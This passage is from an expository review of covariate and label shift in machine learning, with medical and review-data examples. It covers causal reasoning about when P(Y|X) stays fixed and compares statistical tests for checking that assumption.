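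One four-star review had four enthusiastic sentences and ended with a complaint about the number of dipping sauces. All its sentences together averaged about 3.9, while its most intense and last sentences averaged about 3.1, so the rule implied that the review came first. The rule implied the same for 56% of Yelp reviews and 54% of Amazon reviews, but only 39% of app reviews.

These percentages are weak evidence about how people write reviews. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ask the customers, so they had no known cases to check the rule against. The rule also assigns every review to one group or the other, and even a rule unrelated to direction could easily produce a nearly even split. The result weakens the assumption that all review data are anticausal, but it does not reliably show the direction of any one review.

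The causal direction matters most for lukewarm reviews. If customers choose their ratings before writing and a restaurant improves, more of its lukewarm reviews may come from satisfied people who write without enthusiasm. P(rating | text) then changes even if satisfied customers write as they did before. If outside annotators instead guessed the ratings from the text, P(label | text) would stay fixed as long as they kept reading in the same way. The meal may also be a hidden common cause of both the text and the rating, in which case neither P(rating | text) nor P(text | rating) need stay fixed.

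Recent classifications still depend on judgement. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the topic of a news article as an effect of its text, because the content determines the category. They treat a film's genre as a cause of its plot description, because the genre influences the vocabulary and style. But a journalist assigned to cover sport also has the topic before writing. The topic label is an effect of the text if an editor chooses it after reading the finished article, and a cause if it records the journalist's assignment.

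### Risk factors, symptoms and treatment decisions

In medicine, predicting a future illness from risk factors is usually causal, and diagnosing a present illness from symptoms is usually anticausal. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) works out how this difference should affect a model's performance when it is used on a new group of patients.

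Two common criteria for judging such a model are calibration and discrimination. Calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities are right, depends on P(Y|X). Discrimination, or whether ill patients get higher scores than healthy ones, depends on P(X|Y). The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

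Suppose a general practice uses a model that predicts heart disease over the next ten years from age and diabetes, and a diabetes clinic adopts it. If age and diabetes capture enough of the risk, two people with the same values face the same risk in both places, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated. But the clinic's patients all have diabetes, so the model can rank them only by age, and discrimination may fall. By contrast, van Amsterdam predicts that when an illness becomes more common, a model that diagnoses it from symptoms will keep the same discrimination but its calibration will change.

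To check this, van Amsterdam used an existing review of 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular disease models. For each study, he divided the change from the model's original AUC by the amount the original AUC exceeded 0.5, the value for random guessing. As predicted, this relative change varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with a variance about 8.2 times as large (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

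However, the review included only 11 diagnostic models, with 16 validations between them. Differences in sample size could also have affected the variances. More importantly, the review contained no numerical measures of calibration, so the comparison did not test whether P(Y|X) stays fixed in prognosis.

Many clinical models use both causes and effects of a disease as predictors. A model for diagnosing heart attacks, for example, might use age, which is a cause, and chest pain, which is an effect. Van Amsterdam recommends using only causes or only effects where possible, so that calibration or discrimination, respectively, remains dependable. If calibration matters and the model includes effects, users will probably have to recalibrate it in each new setting.

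Some inputs are decisions by medical staff. Butler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. In one that prescribes it at the first signs, it is a much weaker warning. The graph is

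prescribing policy → prescription ← stage of disease → severe dementia

Conditioning on the prescription opens the path between policy and outcome, so P(Y|X) differs between the clinics even if the disease progresses the same way in both. The pen marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious lesions can cause the same problem, because marking habits vary between clinics and a model may learn to treat the marks as signs of cancer.

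The recorded diagnosis, and so the label attached to a given set of measurements, can also change without any change in the patient. Butler and colleagues give two examples. When the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis replaced Sepsis-2, the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. COVID-19 had no code in the international classification of diseases until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

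A diagnosis based on fixed criteria is partly an effect of the measurements, much as an annotator's label is an effect of an image. If doctors diagnose sepsis from blood tests, changing the test results would change the diagnosis. Predicting the infection from those results is anticausal, but predicting the recorded diagnosis is at least partly causal. P(recorded diagnosis | test results) then depends on the definition a hospital uses and on how common infections are among patients whose diagnosis the criteria don't settle.

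Several changes can occur together. In the Serbian influenza data, the prevalence of influenza fell between winters, and fever became a less accurate sign of it.

### Questions to ask before assuming a fixed conditional

*Causality matters in medical imaging* offers a six-step checklist that starts with gathering information about how people collected and labelled the data and ends with drawing the full causal graph. Butler and colleagues would first specify the prediction target, the available inputs and the settings where people will use the model. For the fixed-conditional assumption, the main questions are:

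1. What does the label record, and who or what produced it? If it stands in for something else, such as a writer's intention or an infection, which of the two does the user need to predict?
2. Would altering the input beforehand have changed the label, or would altering the label have changed the input? If neither, what common cause connects them?
3. Did the person who assigned the label know anything that the model will not, such as a blood test or the prevalence of the disease?
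4. Do the source and target use the same definitions and instructions, and are their annotators similarly trained? Asking annotators from both places to label the same cases would test this directly.
5. Which inputs are causes of the label, which are effects, and which are decisions by staff? For effects and decisions, could prevalence, equipment or treatment policy differ in the target?
6. Why do the inputs differ between source and target? Did someone select cases by the recorded inputs alone, or did something change how the inputs arise?
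7. Which important causes of the outcome are missing from the data, and could they be more or less common in the target among people with the same recorded inputs?

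## Testing the assumption with labels from both populations

With labelled cases from both the source and the target, researchers can test the fixed-conditional assumption instead of relying on causal argument alone. The null hypothesis is that P(Y|x) is the same in both populations at every input x they share. The distribution of inputs may differ under this hypothesis, so an ordinary test of whether the two datasets have the same overall distribution is unsuitable. It would reject even if only the inputs had shifted.

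In terms of the domain variable E, the null hypothesis is that Y is independent of E given X, which the graph rule implies when X blocks every path between E and Y. A rejection is therefore evidence against any such graph, although it doesn't show which arrow is missing from the graph. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) notes that few methods exist for comparing entire conditional distributions. Older tests mostly compare averages.

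### Inputs with a few possible values

The simplest case is an input that takes only a few values, such as combinations of age band and smoking status. Suppose that in one of these cells 30% of source patients and 37% of target patients are ill. With 400 patients from each population, the overall rate is 33.5% and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.335 × 0.665 × 2/400) = 3.3 percentage points

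The difference of 7 points is about 2.1 standard errors, just beyond the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. With 100 patients from each population, the same two rates are 1.05 standard errors apart, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that they are equal.

The smaller study provides no evidence that the conditional is fixed, because its 95% confidence interval for the difference between populations runs from about −6 to +20 percentage points. If the true rates are 30% and 37%, a study with 100 patients per population would detect the difference about 18% of the time, and one with 400 would detect it about 55% of the time. A study would need about 710 patients per population, all in the same cell, to detect it 80% of the time.

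Testing 20 cells separately at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. A single test avoids this by summing the squares of the 20 standardised differences. If the conditional is fixed, the sum exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time.

Wide cells cause a different problem, because the mix of patients within a cell can differ between populations, as it did for smokers of strong and light cigarettes. A large enough study would then reject the assumption even if each kind of patient has the same risk in both populations. Narrower cells would reduce this error but contain fewer patients.

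### Why continuous inputs are harder

When inputs are continuous, every comparison is between patients who differ in X at least slightly. Lee and colleagues prove that this obstacle is fundamental when X and Y are continuous, with a joint density in each population. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every pair of populations with the same conditional, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every pair with different conditionals.

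The result holds for any sample sizes, even if X and Y are bounded or the test uses random numbers. Lee and colleagues build on Shah and Peters's 2020 theorem about tests of conditional independence.

Suppose that, at every blood pressure, patients take 30 days on average to recover in the source population and 37 in the target, so the conditional has changed. Now suppose that, in both populations of another pair, patients take 30 days on average if the tenth decimal digit of their blood pressure is even and 37 if it is odd. Almost all source patients have an even digit, and almost all target patients have an odd one.

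In this second pair the conditional is fixed, but the data look the same as in the first pair when blood pressure is read to nine decimal places. A test that rarely rejects the assumption for the second pair must therefore rarely reject it for the first. Reading the tenth place doesn't help, because the same example can be built using the eleventh.

Practical tests exclude such cases by assumption. Some assume that P(Y|X) changes smoothly with X, so that patients with similar blood pressures are comparable. Others assume that the input density ratio, w(x) = Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x), varies regularly enough to be estimated accurately, which would be impossible if it jumped with every tiny change in x. Neither assumption is necessary when X has only a few values and each has enough cases. Testing whether the two joint distributions are equal also requires neither assumption, because shuffling the cases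 between the two samples shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Ranking target cases against weighted source cases

Hu and Lei's test relies on the input density ratio. It adapts conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new case against earlier ones by how well it fits with them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each population's sample into a fitting part and a ranking part.
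2. On the fitting part, estimate w(x) with a classifier trained on the inputs, as for importance weighting.
3. Train a second classifier on the inputs and labels together. Combining the two classifiers' outputs gives an estimate of the score s(x, y) = Pₛ(y|x)/Pₜ(y|x), which is high when the label is more typical of the source.
4. For each target case in the ranking part, calculate the share of source cases with a lower score, weighting each source case by w(x) and breaking ties at random.
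5. Average these shares. Reject if the average is significantly below 1/2.

If the conditional is fixed, the weighted source cases have the same distribution as the target cases. A target case is then as likely to rank above a source case as below it, so the expected average is 1/2. If the conditional has changed, target cases tend to score lower than the weighted source cases. In the cell where 30% of source patients and 37% of target patients are ill, an ill patient scores 0.30/0.37 = 0.81 and a healthy one scores 0.70/0.63 = 1.11, so the expected average is 0.465.

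In the 2020 version of the test, Hu and Lei rank each target case against its own small batch of source cases, which makes the shares independent of each other. A later version averages over all pairs of source and target cases.

A poor estimate of the score makes the test less likely to detect a change but does not cause false alarms, because the expected average is 1/2 for any score when the conditional is fixed. A poor estimate of w(x) does cause false alarms. In one simulation with a fixed conditional, five inputs and a nominal error rate of 5%, Hu and Lei's test rejected 5.7% of the time when logistic regression was used to estimate both the score and w(x) from 5,000 target cases. With random forests, a more flexible kind of classifier, it rejected every time. With the true w(x) and the random forest's score, it rejected 5.6% of the time.

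More data can make such false alarms more common. With random forests and 200 target cases, the test rejected in 21.5% of simulations. A larger sample reduces the random variation in the average, so the remaining error in the weights is more likely to cause a rejection.

Estimating w(x) requires no labels, so Hu and Lei suggest using plentiful unlabelled target inputs for that step and saving the scarce labelled cases for the score. They also propose judging the estimate by how often the classifier mistakes held-out source inputs for target inputs. This error rate is useful for comparing two classifiers on the same data, but it is harder to interpret by itself. Even the best possible classifier makes many mistakes when the inputs have hardly shifted, and an error rate near zero may be a sign of poor overlap.

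### Noise from aerofoils

Hu and Lei tried the test on 1,503 measurements from a NASA dataset, in which the label is the sound level of an aerofoil and the inputs include air speed and angle of attack. When they split the data at random, or resampled one half according to its inputs, the conditional was fixed by design, and the test rejected the assumption between 3.8% and 7.4% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. When they split the data by sound level, which changes the conditional, the test clearly rejected it.

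Splitting the data by air speed gave conflicting results. The p-value was 0.003 or less when logistic regression estimated the ratios, and between 0.29 and 0.50 when a neural network did. Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because it was better at telling the two groups' inputs apart.

However, they had removed air speed from the inputs after using it to split the data. Air speed thus became an unrecorded cause of the noise, with a different distribution in each group. Under the graph rule, P(Y|X) can therefore differ between the groups. No one knows whether it does, so this split cannot show whether the test works.

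### Reducing the damage from wrong weights

In Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, the aim is to make the ranking test less sensitive to errors in w(x). (A U-statistic is an average over pairs or larger groups of cases, such as every pairing of a source case with a target case.) For a source case (x, y) and a target case (x′, y′), the original test averages w(x) whenever s(x, y) < s(x′, y′), and zero otherwise. Chen and Lei add the correction

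α(x′) − w(x) α(x)

where α(x) is the probability that a source case with input x scores lower than a randomly chosen target case. When w(x) is right, the correction averages zero. When w(x) is wrong, the correction removes most of the resulting bias, provided that the estimate of α(x) is reasonably good.

Suppose the estimate of w(x) is too high by 0.1 at every input, and α(x) is 0.5 but is estimated as 0.45. The original average is too high by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the corrected average is off by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. In general, the remaining bias is the average product of the two errors. The test can therefore be valid even if both estimates converge fairly slowly as the sample grows, as estimates from flexible machine learning methods often do.

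In simulations with five inputs, the corrected test had false alarm rates between 3.4% and 6.2%. The uncorrected test was too conservative, with false alarm rates of 2% or less, and it detected a real change less often. With a sample size of 250 in the ranking step, the uncorrected test detected the change 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the corrected test.

With 500 inputs and the same sample size, the correction cut the false alarm rate from 61% to 15%, still three times the nominal rate. At a sample size of 2,000, it cut the rate from 25% to 7.6%.

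Chen and Lei also split the aerofoil data at the median air speed and randomly moved 5% of the measurements to the other group. They state that the conditional is fixed because the split follows an input, which is true if air speed remains an input. Then w(x) is about 1/19 below the median speed and 19 above it. A linear logistic regression can't represent such a jump, and the test wrongly rejected the assumption when it used this kind of regression, with an average of 0.38 instead of 0.5.

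With a combination of several learning methods, the average was 0.52 and the test did not reject. But the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.019 to 0.056. If a changed conditional had lowered the true average to 0.45, a test with this standard error would have detected the change only about a quarter of the time.

### Comparing labels at similar inputs

Another approach avoids density ratios and compares the labels of source and target cases with similar inputs. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, measure the difference at each input x by the conditional energy distance, whose square is

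2 E|Yₛ − Yₜ| − E|Yₛ − Yₛ′| − E|Yₜ − Yₜ′|

where every label comes from a case with input x, and Yₛ′ and Yₜ′ are the labels of second, independent cases from the source and target. If the two conditionals are the same, labels from different populations are no further apart on average than labels from the same population, and the distance is zero. If they differ in any way, it is positive. For illness rates of 30% and 37%, the expression equals 0.896 − 0.420 − 0.466 = 0.010.

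Since exact matches don't occur, Yan and Zhang give each case a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. They then combine the results for all x, weighting each x by the square of Pₛ(x)Pₜ(x). This avoids the enormous weights that density ratios produce when overlap is poor. But inputs that are rare in either population hardly count, so the test may miss a change that affects only them.

The procedure estimates how large the total would be by chance by keeping every input and drawing a new label for it from nearby cases in the pooled data, so that the artificial samples have the same conditional in both populations. Repeating this several hundred times gives a range of totals to compare with the real one. Yan and Zhang also describe a version that measures how similar labels are with a kernel, a function that is largest for identical labels and decreases as they become more different.

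In simulations with one input and only 50 or 100 cases per population, both versions had false alarm rates between 3.6% and 6.0%. With 100 cases per population, both detected a doubled slope about 96% of the time. They detected a doubled noise variance less often, the energy distance version 28% of the time and the kernel version 49%.

The test's main weakness is that it works poorly with many inputs. Cases that are close on one input are usually far apart when compared on ten, so the test has to compare cases that are less similar. Yan and Zhang show that the resulting bias is no longer negligible once there are four or more inputs. Computing time also grows with the fourth power of the sample size, so the test takes about 16 times as long when the data doubles.

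This method can also show where the conditional has changed. Yan and Zhang analysed 88 runs of an experimental engine, treating runs with low and high compression ratios as two populations. The label was the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and the input was the richness of the fuel mixture. The p-value was about 0.02 for mixtures with a richness below 0.95 and about 0.54 for richer ones. A model fitted at one compression ratio might therefore still work for the richer mixtures at the other.

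The lower p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the division at 0.95 matches a pattern visible in plots of the same data. The higher one comes from fewer than 88 runs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference for rich mixtures. A 2025 revision by Yan, Li and Zhang develops both local and global tests.

Researchers can sometimes observe labels from both populations at exactly the same inputs, for example by asking annotators at two hospitals to label the same scans. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) deals with such data. Because the inputs are identical, the test needs no density ratio to correct for differences between them. It can detect differences between annotators, but not between the two hospitals' patients.

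### Adapting other tests

Statisticians have developed many tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. Yan and Zhang object to using them here with E as one of the variables, because E isn't random. The tests usually assume that every case is a random draw from one mixed population, but a researcher who collects 1,000 cases from each population fixes the number from each in advance.

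Lee and colleagues solve this by discarding a few cases. Their procedure draws the number of source cases at random, as if by tossing a coin for each case, and takes that many from the source and the rest from the target. The total is slightly smaller than the full sample so that neither population is likely to have too few cases. If one does, the test does not reject. With 1,000 cases from each population and the setting used in their experiments, the procedure keeps 1,892 of the 2,000. They prove that the original test's large-sample guarantees still hold.

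One of the converted tests, the generalised covariance measure, uses the inputs to predict the label and, separately, the population. It rejects the fixed-conditional assumption if the two prediction errors are correlated, which would mean that the population carries information about the label beyond that in the inputs. Both predictions must be accurate. The test can miss a change that raises labels at some inputs and lowers them at others, because the two effects may cancel. It can also miss a change that affects only the spread of the labels.

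Lee and colleagues' second method weights the source by w(x), as the ranking test does. Any test that compares two whole datasets then becomes a test of the fixed-conditional assumption. One version trains a classifier to tell target cases from weighted source cases and rejects the assumption if the classifier does better than chance on held-out data. Another uses a kernel to check whether cases are more similar within each dataset than between the two.

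Both versions need a good estimate of w(x). If the weights are wrong, the inputs of the two datasets still differ after weighting, which can make the test reject even when P(Y|X) is the same. This problem disappears when w(x) is known, as when a researcher selected cases by a documented rule. Lee and colleagues mention a permutation test by Bordino and Berrett (2026) that could be used in that situation. It tests whether a ratio of two densities is proportional to a known function.

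### Twelve tests compared

Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests on simulated data with ten inputs. To change the conditional in one scenario, they added half a unit to every label in one population. In the version with poor overlap, the averages of four inputs differed by one standard deviation between the populations. In the version with good overlap, they kept only cases whose inputs all lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how often seven of the tests rejected the assumption at a sample size of 2,000 and a nominal error rate of 5%.

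| Test | Good overlap, fixed conditional | Good overlap, changed conditional | Poor overlap, fixed conditional | Poor overlap, changed conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 6.4% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted kernel | 6.2% | 100% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Ranking test (Hu and Lei) | 6.2% | 99.6% | 3.0% | 68.8% |
| Corrected ranking test (Chen and Lei) | 4.4% | 99.4% | 6.0% | 67.4% |
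| Conditional energy distance (Yan and colleagues) | 6.0% | 98.8% | 5.8% | 52.0% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 6.0% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 70.2% |
| Gain in predictive accuracy from knowing the population | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

With poor overlap, the weighted classifier and the weighted kernel test hardly ever detected the change because weighting greatly reduced the effective sample size. In this design the true weights average 1, but their squares average e⁴, or about 55. By the usual formula, 1,000 weighted cases are then equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones. The ranking tests also use weights but did much better, perhaps because they compare a single score that picks out differences in the label.

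Avoiding density ratios didn't remove the problem either. The conditional energy distance and the generalised covariance measure also detected the change less often with poor overlap. (The restricted range of inputs also made the labels less variable, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.)

No test was best in every scenario. The test based on predictive accuracy was useless in this scenario, but did well in another where the change was mainly in the noise. The generalised covariance measure did well in this scenario and poorly in the other. Small samples also caused false alarms. With good overlap and a sample size of 200, the weighted classifier wrongly rejected a fixed conditional 21.6% of the time.

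Lee and colleagues also used two real datasets, one of diamond prices and one of the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Most of the tests that rely on w(x) had false alarm rates close to 5% on the diamond data, which has six inputs. On the superconductor data, which has 81 inputs, several of these tests, especially the classifier tests, had too many false alarms when the researchers estimated w(x) with linear logistic regression. Using the more flexible kernel logistic regression reduced the false alarms considerably.

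Only the inputs in these experiments were realistic. To create a fixed conditional, Lee and colleagues drew the labels at random, independently of the inputs, so the price of a diamond no longer depended on its weight. The results show how well the tests work on real inputs, but not whether they work when the relation between inputs and labels is complicated.

### Interpreting the result

Hu and Lei conclude only that methods for covariate shift may be plausible if the test does not reject. How plausible they are depends on which differences between the populations the test could have detected. To estimate this, researchers can start with data in which the conditional is fixed, such as two random halves of the source resampled to resemble the two sets of inputs. They then alter the labels in one half by an amount that would matter in practice and run the test. If it rarely rejects the altered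 data, its failure to reject the real data is only weak evidence that the conditional is fixed. When the inputs take only a few values, a confidence interval for the difference between the populations at each value gives the same information more directly.

Even a powerful test checks the assumption only for inputs that occur in both populations, and an overall result may not show how few of the target's cases have such inputs. The result also applies only to the populations that supplied the labels. If a hospital compares two winters and finds no change in the relation between fever and influenza, a new virus could still change that relation in the third winter.

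The test may reject because of a difference too small to matter. With 100,000 patients from each population in one cell, illness rates of 30% and 30.5% differ by 2.4 standard errors, so the test rejects, but few decisions would depend on half a percentage point. The test does not measure how much a change in the conditional affects a model's accuracy. Bad weights can also produce a rejection on their own, so it is worth repeating the test with a different estimate of w(x) before looking for a cause.

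The target labels used to test the assumption could also be used to refit the model. With many thousands of them, training a new model on the target population may make testing unnecessary. The tests are most useful when there are too few labels to train a good model but enough to detect a change that would matter. For example, a hospital may have checked the diagnoses of several hundred of its own patients and want to know whether it can rely on a model trained elsewhere.

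## What can be checked without labels from the target

Without target labels, researchers have only labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. No amount of such data can refute the fixed-conditional assumption.

The proof is short. Take any distribution of target inputs, Pₜ(x), that satisfies overlap, and define

P*(x, y) = Pₜ(x) Pₛ(y|x)

This is a valid joint distribution with the target's inputs and the source's conditional. Whatever the target inputs look like, a population with a fixed conditional could have produced them. (Without overlap, the source leaves the conditional undefined at the new inputs, so they can't contradict the assumption either.)

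Any other conditional could replace Pₛ(y|x) in this formula, so the target inputs can't confirm the assumption. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine its target accuracy only if, together with assumptions about the shift, they determine Pₜ(y|x). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two inputs, only one of which keeps a fixed conditional. The source labels and target inputs are the same whichever one it is.

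In the earlier example of a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, positive results rose from 5.85% in the source to 22% in the target. At least three explanations fit:

| What stayed the same | Prevalence in the target | Chance of illness after a positive test | Wrong test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(illness \| result), as in covariate shift | 3.5% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
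| P(result \| illness), as in label shift | 20% | 81.8% | 6.0% |
| Prevalence and sensitivity, but not specificity | 1% | 4.1% | 21.2% |

The first prevalence is 0.22 × 15.4% + 0.78 × 0.1%. The second is the value of p that solves 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.22. In the third row, a faulty batch of tests gives positive results to 21.3% of healthy people instead of 5%.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate target accuracy. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the classifier's source accuracy, then use the share of target cases above it as the estimate. On image and language benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the only target data the method uses are the inputs, so its estimate would be the same for all three rows of the table and could be right for at most one. Garg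 and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts.

### Label shift can be refuted

Unlike covariate shift, label shift restricts what the target inputs can look like. If P(X|Y) is fixed, they must be a mixture of the source's inputs for each label:

Pₜ(x) = p Pₛ(x | ill) + (1 − p) Pₛ(x | healthy), for some p between 0 and 1

For the diagnostic test, the share of positives must therefore lie between 5% and 90%. If 95% of a large target sample tested positive, this would rule out label shift, because only about 90% would test positive even if everyone were ill. A fixed P(illness | result) would still be possible.

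More detailed inputs make the condition stricter. Suppose the test distinguishes weak from strong positives, and 20% of ill people test weakly positive and 70% strongly positive, compared with 4% and 1% of healthy people. If 22% of the target tests positive, label shift implies a prevalence of 20%, with 7.2% weak positives and 14.8% strong ones. If the target instead had 15% weak and 7% strong positives, no prevalence would fit both figures.

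Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned this condition into a statistical test. They reduce the inputs to a single score, such as a classifier's output, and find the mixture of the source's score distributions that comes closest to the target's. They then simulate data in which label shift holds and count how often the remaining distance is at least as large as the real one. (They point out that the test of Lipton and colleagues has a different purpose. It takes label shift for granted and asks whether the prevalence has changed.)

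The label shift assumption can be false even when the data pass this check. In one simulation, source cases with label 0 score 0 on average and those with label 1 score 2. If the target's label-0 cases also score 2 on average, P(X|Y) has changed, but the target looks exactly like a population in which every case has label 1. The check would also miss the faulty batch of diagnostic tests, because 22% lies between 5% and 90%.

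Passing is stronger evidence when the condition is harder to meet. With a yes-or-no test, almost any moderate rise in positives would pass. If the graded test gave exactly 7.2% weak and 14.8% strong positives, a change unrelated to prevalence could explain this only by coincidence. That result would be indirect evidence of label shift, and therefore of a change in P(Y|X), but it would not refute the fixed-conditional assumption.

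### What further assumptions add

The fixed-conditional assumption has no testable consequences for the target inputs, but a causal argument for it may have some. Consider again a model that predicts an illness from a risk factor and a symptom, with the graph

E → risk factor → illness → symptom

Besides a fixed P(illness | risk factor, symptom), this graph implies a fixed P(symptom | risk factor), which researchers can check without labels.

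In the earlier example, 20% of people with the risk factor are ill, and the symptom affects 50% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. The symptom should therefore affect 18% of people with the risk factor in both populations. If it affects 34% of them in the target, the graph is wrong. Another condition may have raised the rate of the symptom among healthy people to 30%, in which case someone with both the risk factor and the symptom has a 29% chance of being ill. Or the risk of illness among people with the risk factor may have risen to 60%, which would make that chance 88%. The chance could still be 56%, as in the source, but the graph no longer justifies assuming so.

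If the share is still 18%, that supports the claim that the illness arises in the same way in both populations. Magliacane and colleagues note that such a result can rule out a direct arrow from E to the label. A higher risk of illness would also have made the symptom more common, unless another change exactly cancelled the increase, which their faithfulness assumption excludes.

Under other assumptions, unlabelled inputs can be used even when P(Y|X) has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the labels and a few inputs shift together, and gives conditions under which a model's target performance can be determined from unlabelled data. In *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) assume a linear model, Y = βX + ε, in which a hidden common cause makes the error ε correlated with X.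 They also assume that the error has mean zero in every domain and that its covariance with X stays the same.

For example, let β be 2, and let both the variance of X and its covariance with ε be 1. If X has mean μ, the best linear prediction of Y is 2x + (x − μ). This is 3x − 1 in a source where μ = 1, and 3x − 3 in a target where μ = 3. The source predictor is therefore too high by 2 everywhere in the target, and the mean of the unlabelled target inputs is enough to correct it.

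This correction depends on the model having no constant term. If the true relation were Y = 3X − 1 + noise, with no hidden common cause, the source line would be the same and would need no correction. Source data and target inputs alone can't show which model is right.

### Locating a change under additive noise

Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a way to find out whether a change in an effect's distribution comes from its cause or from the mechanism. They assume that E = φ(C) + N, where E here is the effect and the noise N is independent of the cause C. The distribution of E is then the convolution of two distributions, which means the distribution of a sum of independent quantities:

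P(E) = P(φ(C)) * P(N)

The function φ must be the same in both populations, and only one of the two distributions on the right may have changed. Labelled source data show what each distribution was originally.

One version of the method requires that the noise is normally distributed with an average of zero and that φ(C) can't be split into a sum of two independent varying quantities. The bag-filling machine described earlier meets both conditions. Its two settings produce averages of 490 and 510 grams, and its noise has a standard deviation of 5 grams. Given a new log of weights without settings, the method removes the widest bell curve that leaves a valid distribution. The result is two spikes whose heights show how often people used each setting. If the spikes are now 30% and 70% instead of 50% each, people are using the settings differently. If they are still equal but the bell curve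 is wider, the noise has changed.

The other version uses Fourier transforms, which describe a distribution in terms of waves of different frequencies. The transform of a convolution is the product of the transforms of the two distributions, so it is zero wherever either transform is zero. In the cold store from the earlier example, temperatures range evenly over 4 degrees and thermometer errors over 2. The transform of the temperatures is zero at ¼ cycle per degree, but the transform of the errors is not. If this zero disappears from the transform of the target readings, the temperatures must have changed. If it persists, the errors have probably changed instead, although a temperature range of exactly 8 degrees would also preserve it.

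Once the changed part is known, it may be possible to recover its new distribution and calculate the target's P(Y|X). But a thermometer that reads one degree too high produces the same readings as a store that is one degree warmer. The method would attribute the higher readings to a warmer store, because it assumes that φ has not changed. Schölkopf and colleagues call these "rough ideas" and do not evaluate them.

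This method doesn't test the fixed-conditional assumption. In anticausal prediction, where the unlabelled inputs are effects, it assumes that either P(Y) or P(X|Y) has changed, and either change usually alters P(Y|X). In causal prediction, the unlabelled inputs are causes and contain no information about the noise in the label, so the method would need unpaired target labels.

### Agreement among several sources

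With labels from several source domains, researchers can use the tests in the previous section to check whether P(Y|X) differs among the sources. If it does, it may well differ in the target too. Some methods assume that if P(Y|X) is the same in all the sources, it is also the same in the target. Magliacane and colleagues attribute this assumption to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues and point out that it can fail in simple cases.

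Suppose the source hospitals differ only in how common the risk factor is. P(illness | risk factor, symptom) is then the same in all of them and passes any test of invariance. But it changes in a target hospital where another condition also causes the symptom. Comparing the source hospitals could not have revealed this, because none of them differed in that way.

More sources help if they vary in the ways the target might. Suppose that P(Y|X) departs from its usual form in a quarter of all hospitals. Ten hospitals chosen at random would all have the usual form about 6% of the time, so ten hospitals can agree perfectly while there is still a substantial risk that the eleventh differs. The target is also seldom chosen at random, and often comes from a later period or a different country. García Meixide and Ríos Insua warn that when there are hidden common causes, methods based on invariance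 may select inputs that are not causes and discard inputs that are.

Magliacane and colleagues replace the general assumption with more specific causal ones. Suppose the rate of illness differs between the source hospitals, but is the same in all of them among people with the same risk factor status. Suppose also that the symptom is equally common in every source hospital among people with the same illness status. Magliacane and colleagues prove that predicting from the risk factor alone is then safe, if the target does not affect the illness directly and independences involving the illness in the sources also hold in the target. They also assume faithfulness, and that E is not an effect of the recorded variables and shares no hidden common cause with them. Their method would therefore leave out the symptom. If the method finds no set of inputs that is provably safe, it makes no prediction.

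### Labelling a few target cases

A few target labels can distinguish between explanations that unlimited unlabelled inputs can't, particularly if researchers label the cases on which the explanations disagree most. For the diagnostic test, these are the positives, of whom 15.4% are ill under covariate shift and 81.8% under label shift. The probability that at least five of ten randomly chosen positives are ill is about 1% under covariate shift and more than 99% under label shift. Labelling only positives doesn't bias this comparison, because selecting cases by their inputs leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Ten labels would not reliably distinguish covariate shift from the faulty batch, under which 4.1% of positives are ill.

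Vaz and colleagues use small labelled samples from the target to improve estimates of prevalence. They average the prevalence among the labelled target cases with the estimate that assumes label shift, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. In experiments with 10 to 50 target labels, averaging reduced the error by about 30% when the two estimates were similarly accurate. If the label shift assumption is false, the second estimate is biased, and so is the average. A large difference between the two estimates is a reason to suspect that the assumption is false.

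### Bounds that allow a limited change

If labels are unobtainable, researchers can assume that P(Y|X) has changed by at most some stated amount and report a range. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, weight the source cases to correct for the covariate shift, then widen the prediction intervals to allow for a limited Y|X shift. They measure that shift at each input by a divergence, such as

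Σ Pₜ(y|x) log[Pₜ(y|x) / Pₛ(y|x)], summed over all labels y

and assume that it is at most ρ at essentially every input. A rise in the risk of illness from 30% to 37% gives a divergence of about 0.011. With ρ = 0.01, an interval that should contain the true label 90% of the time in the target must contain it 93.7% of the time in the weighted source. With ρ = 0.04, the figure is 96.4%.

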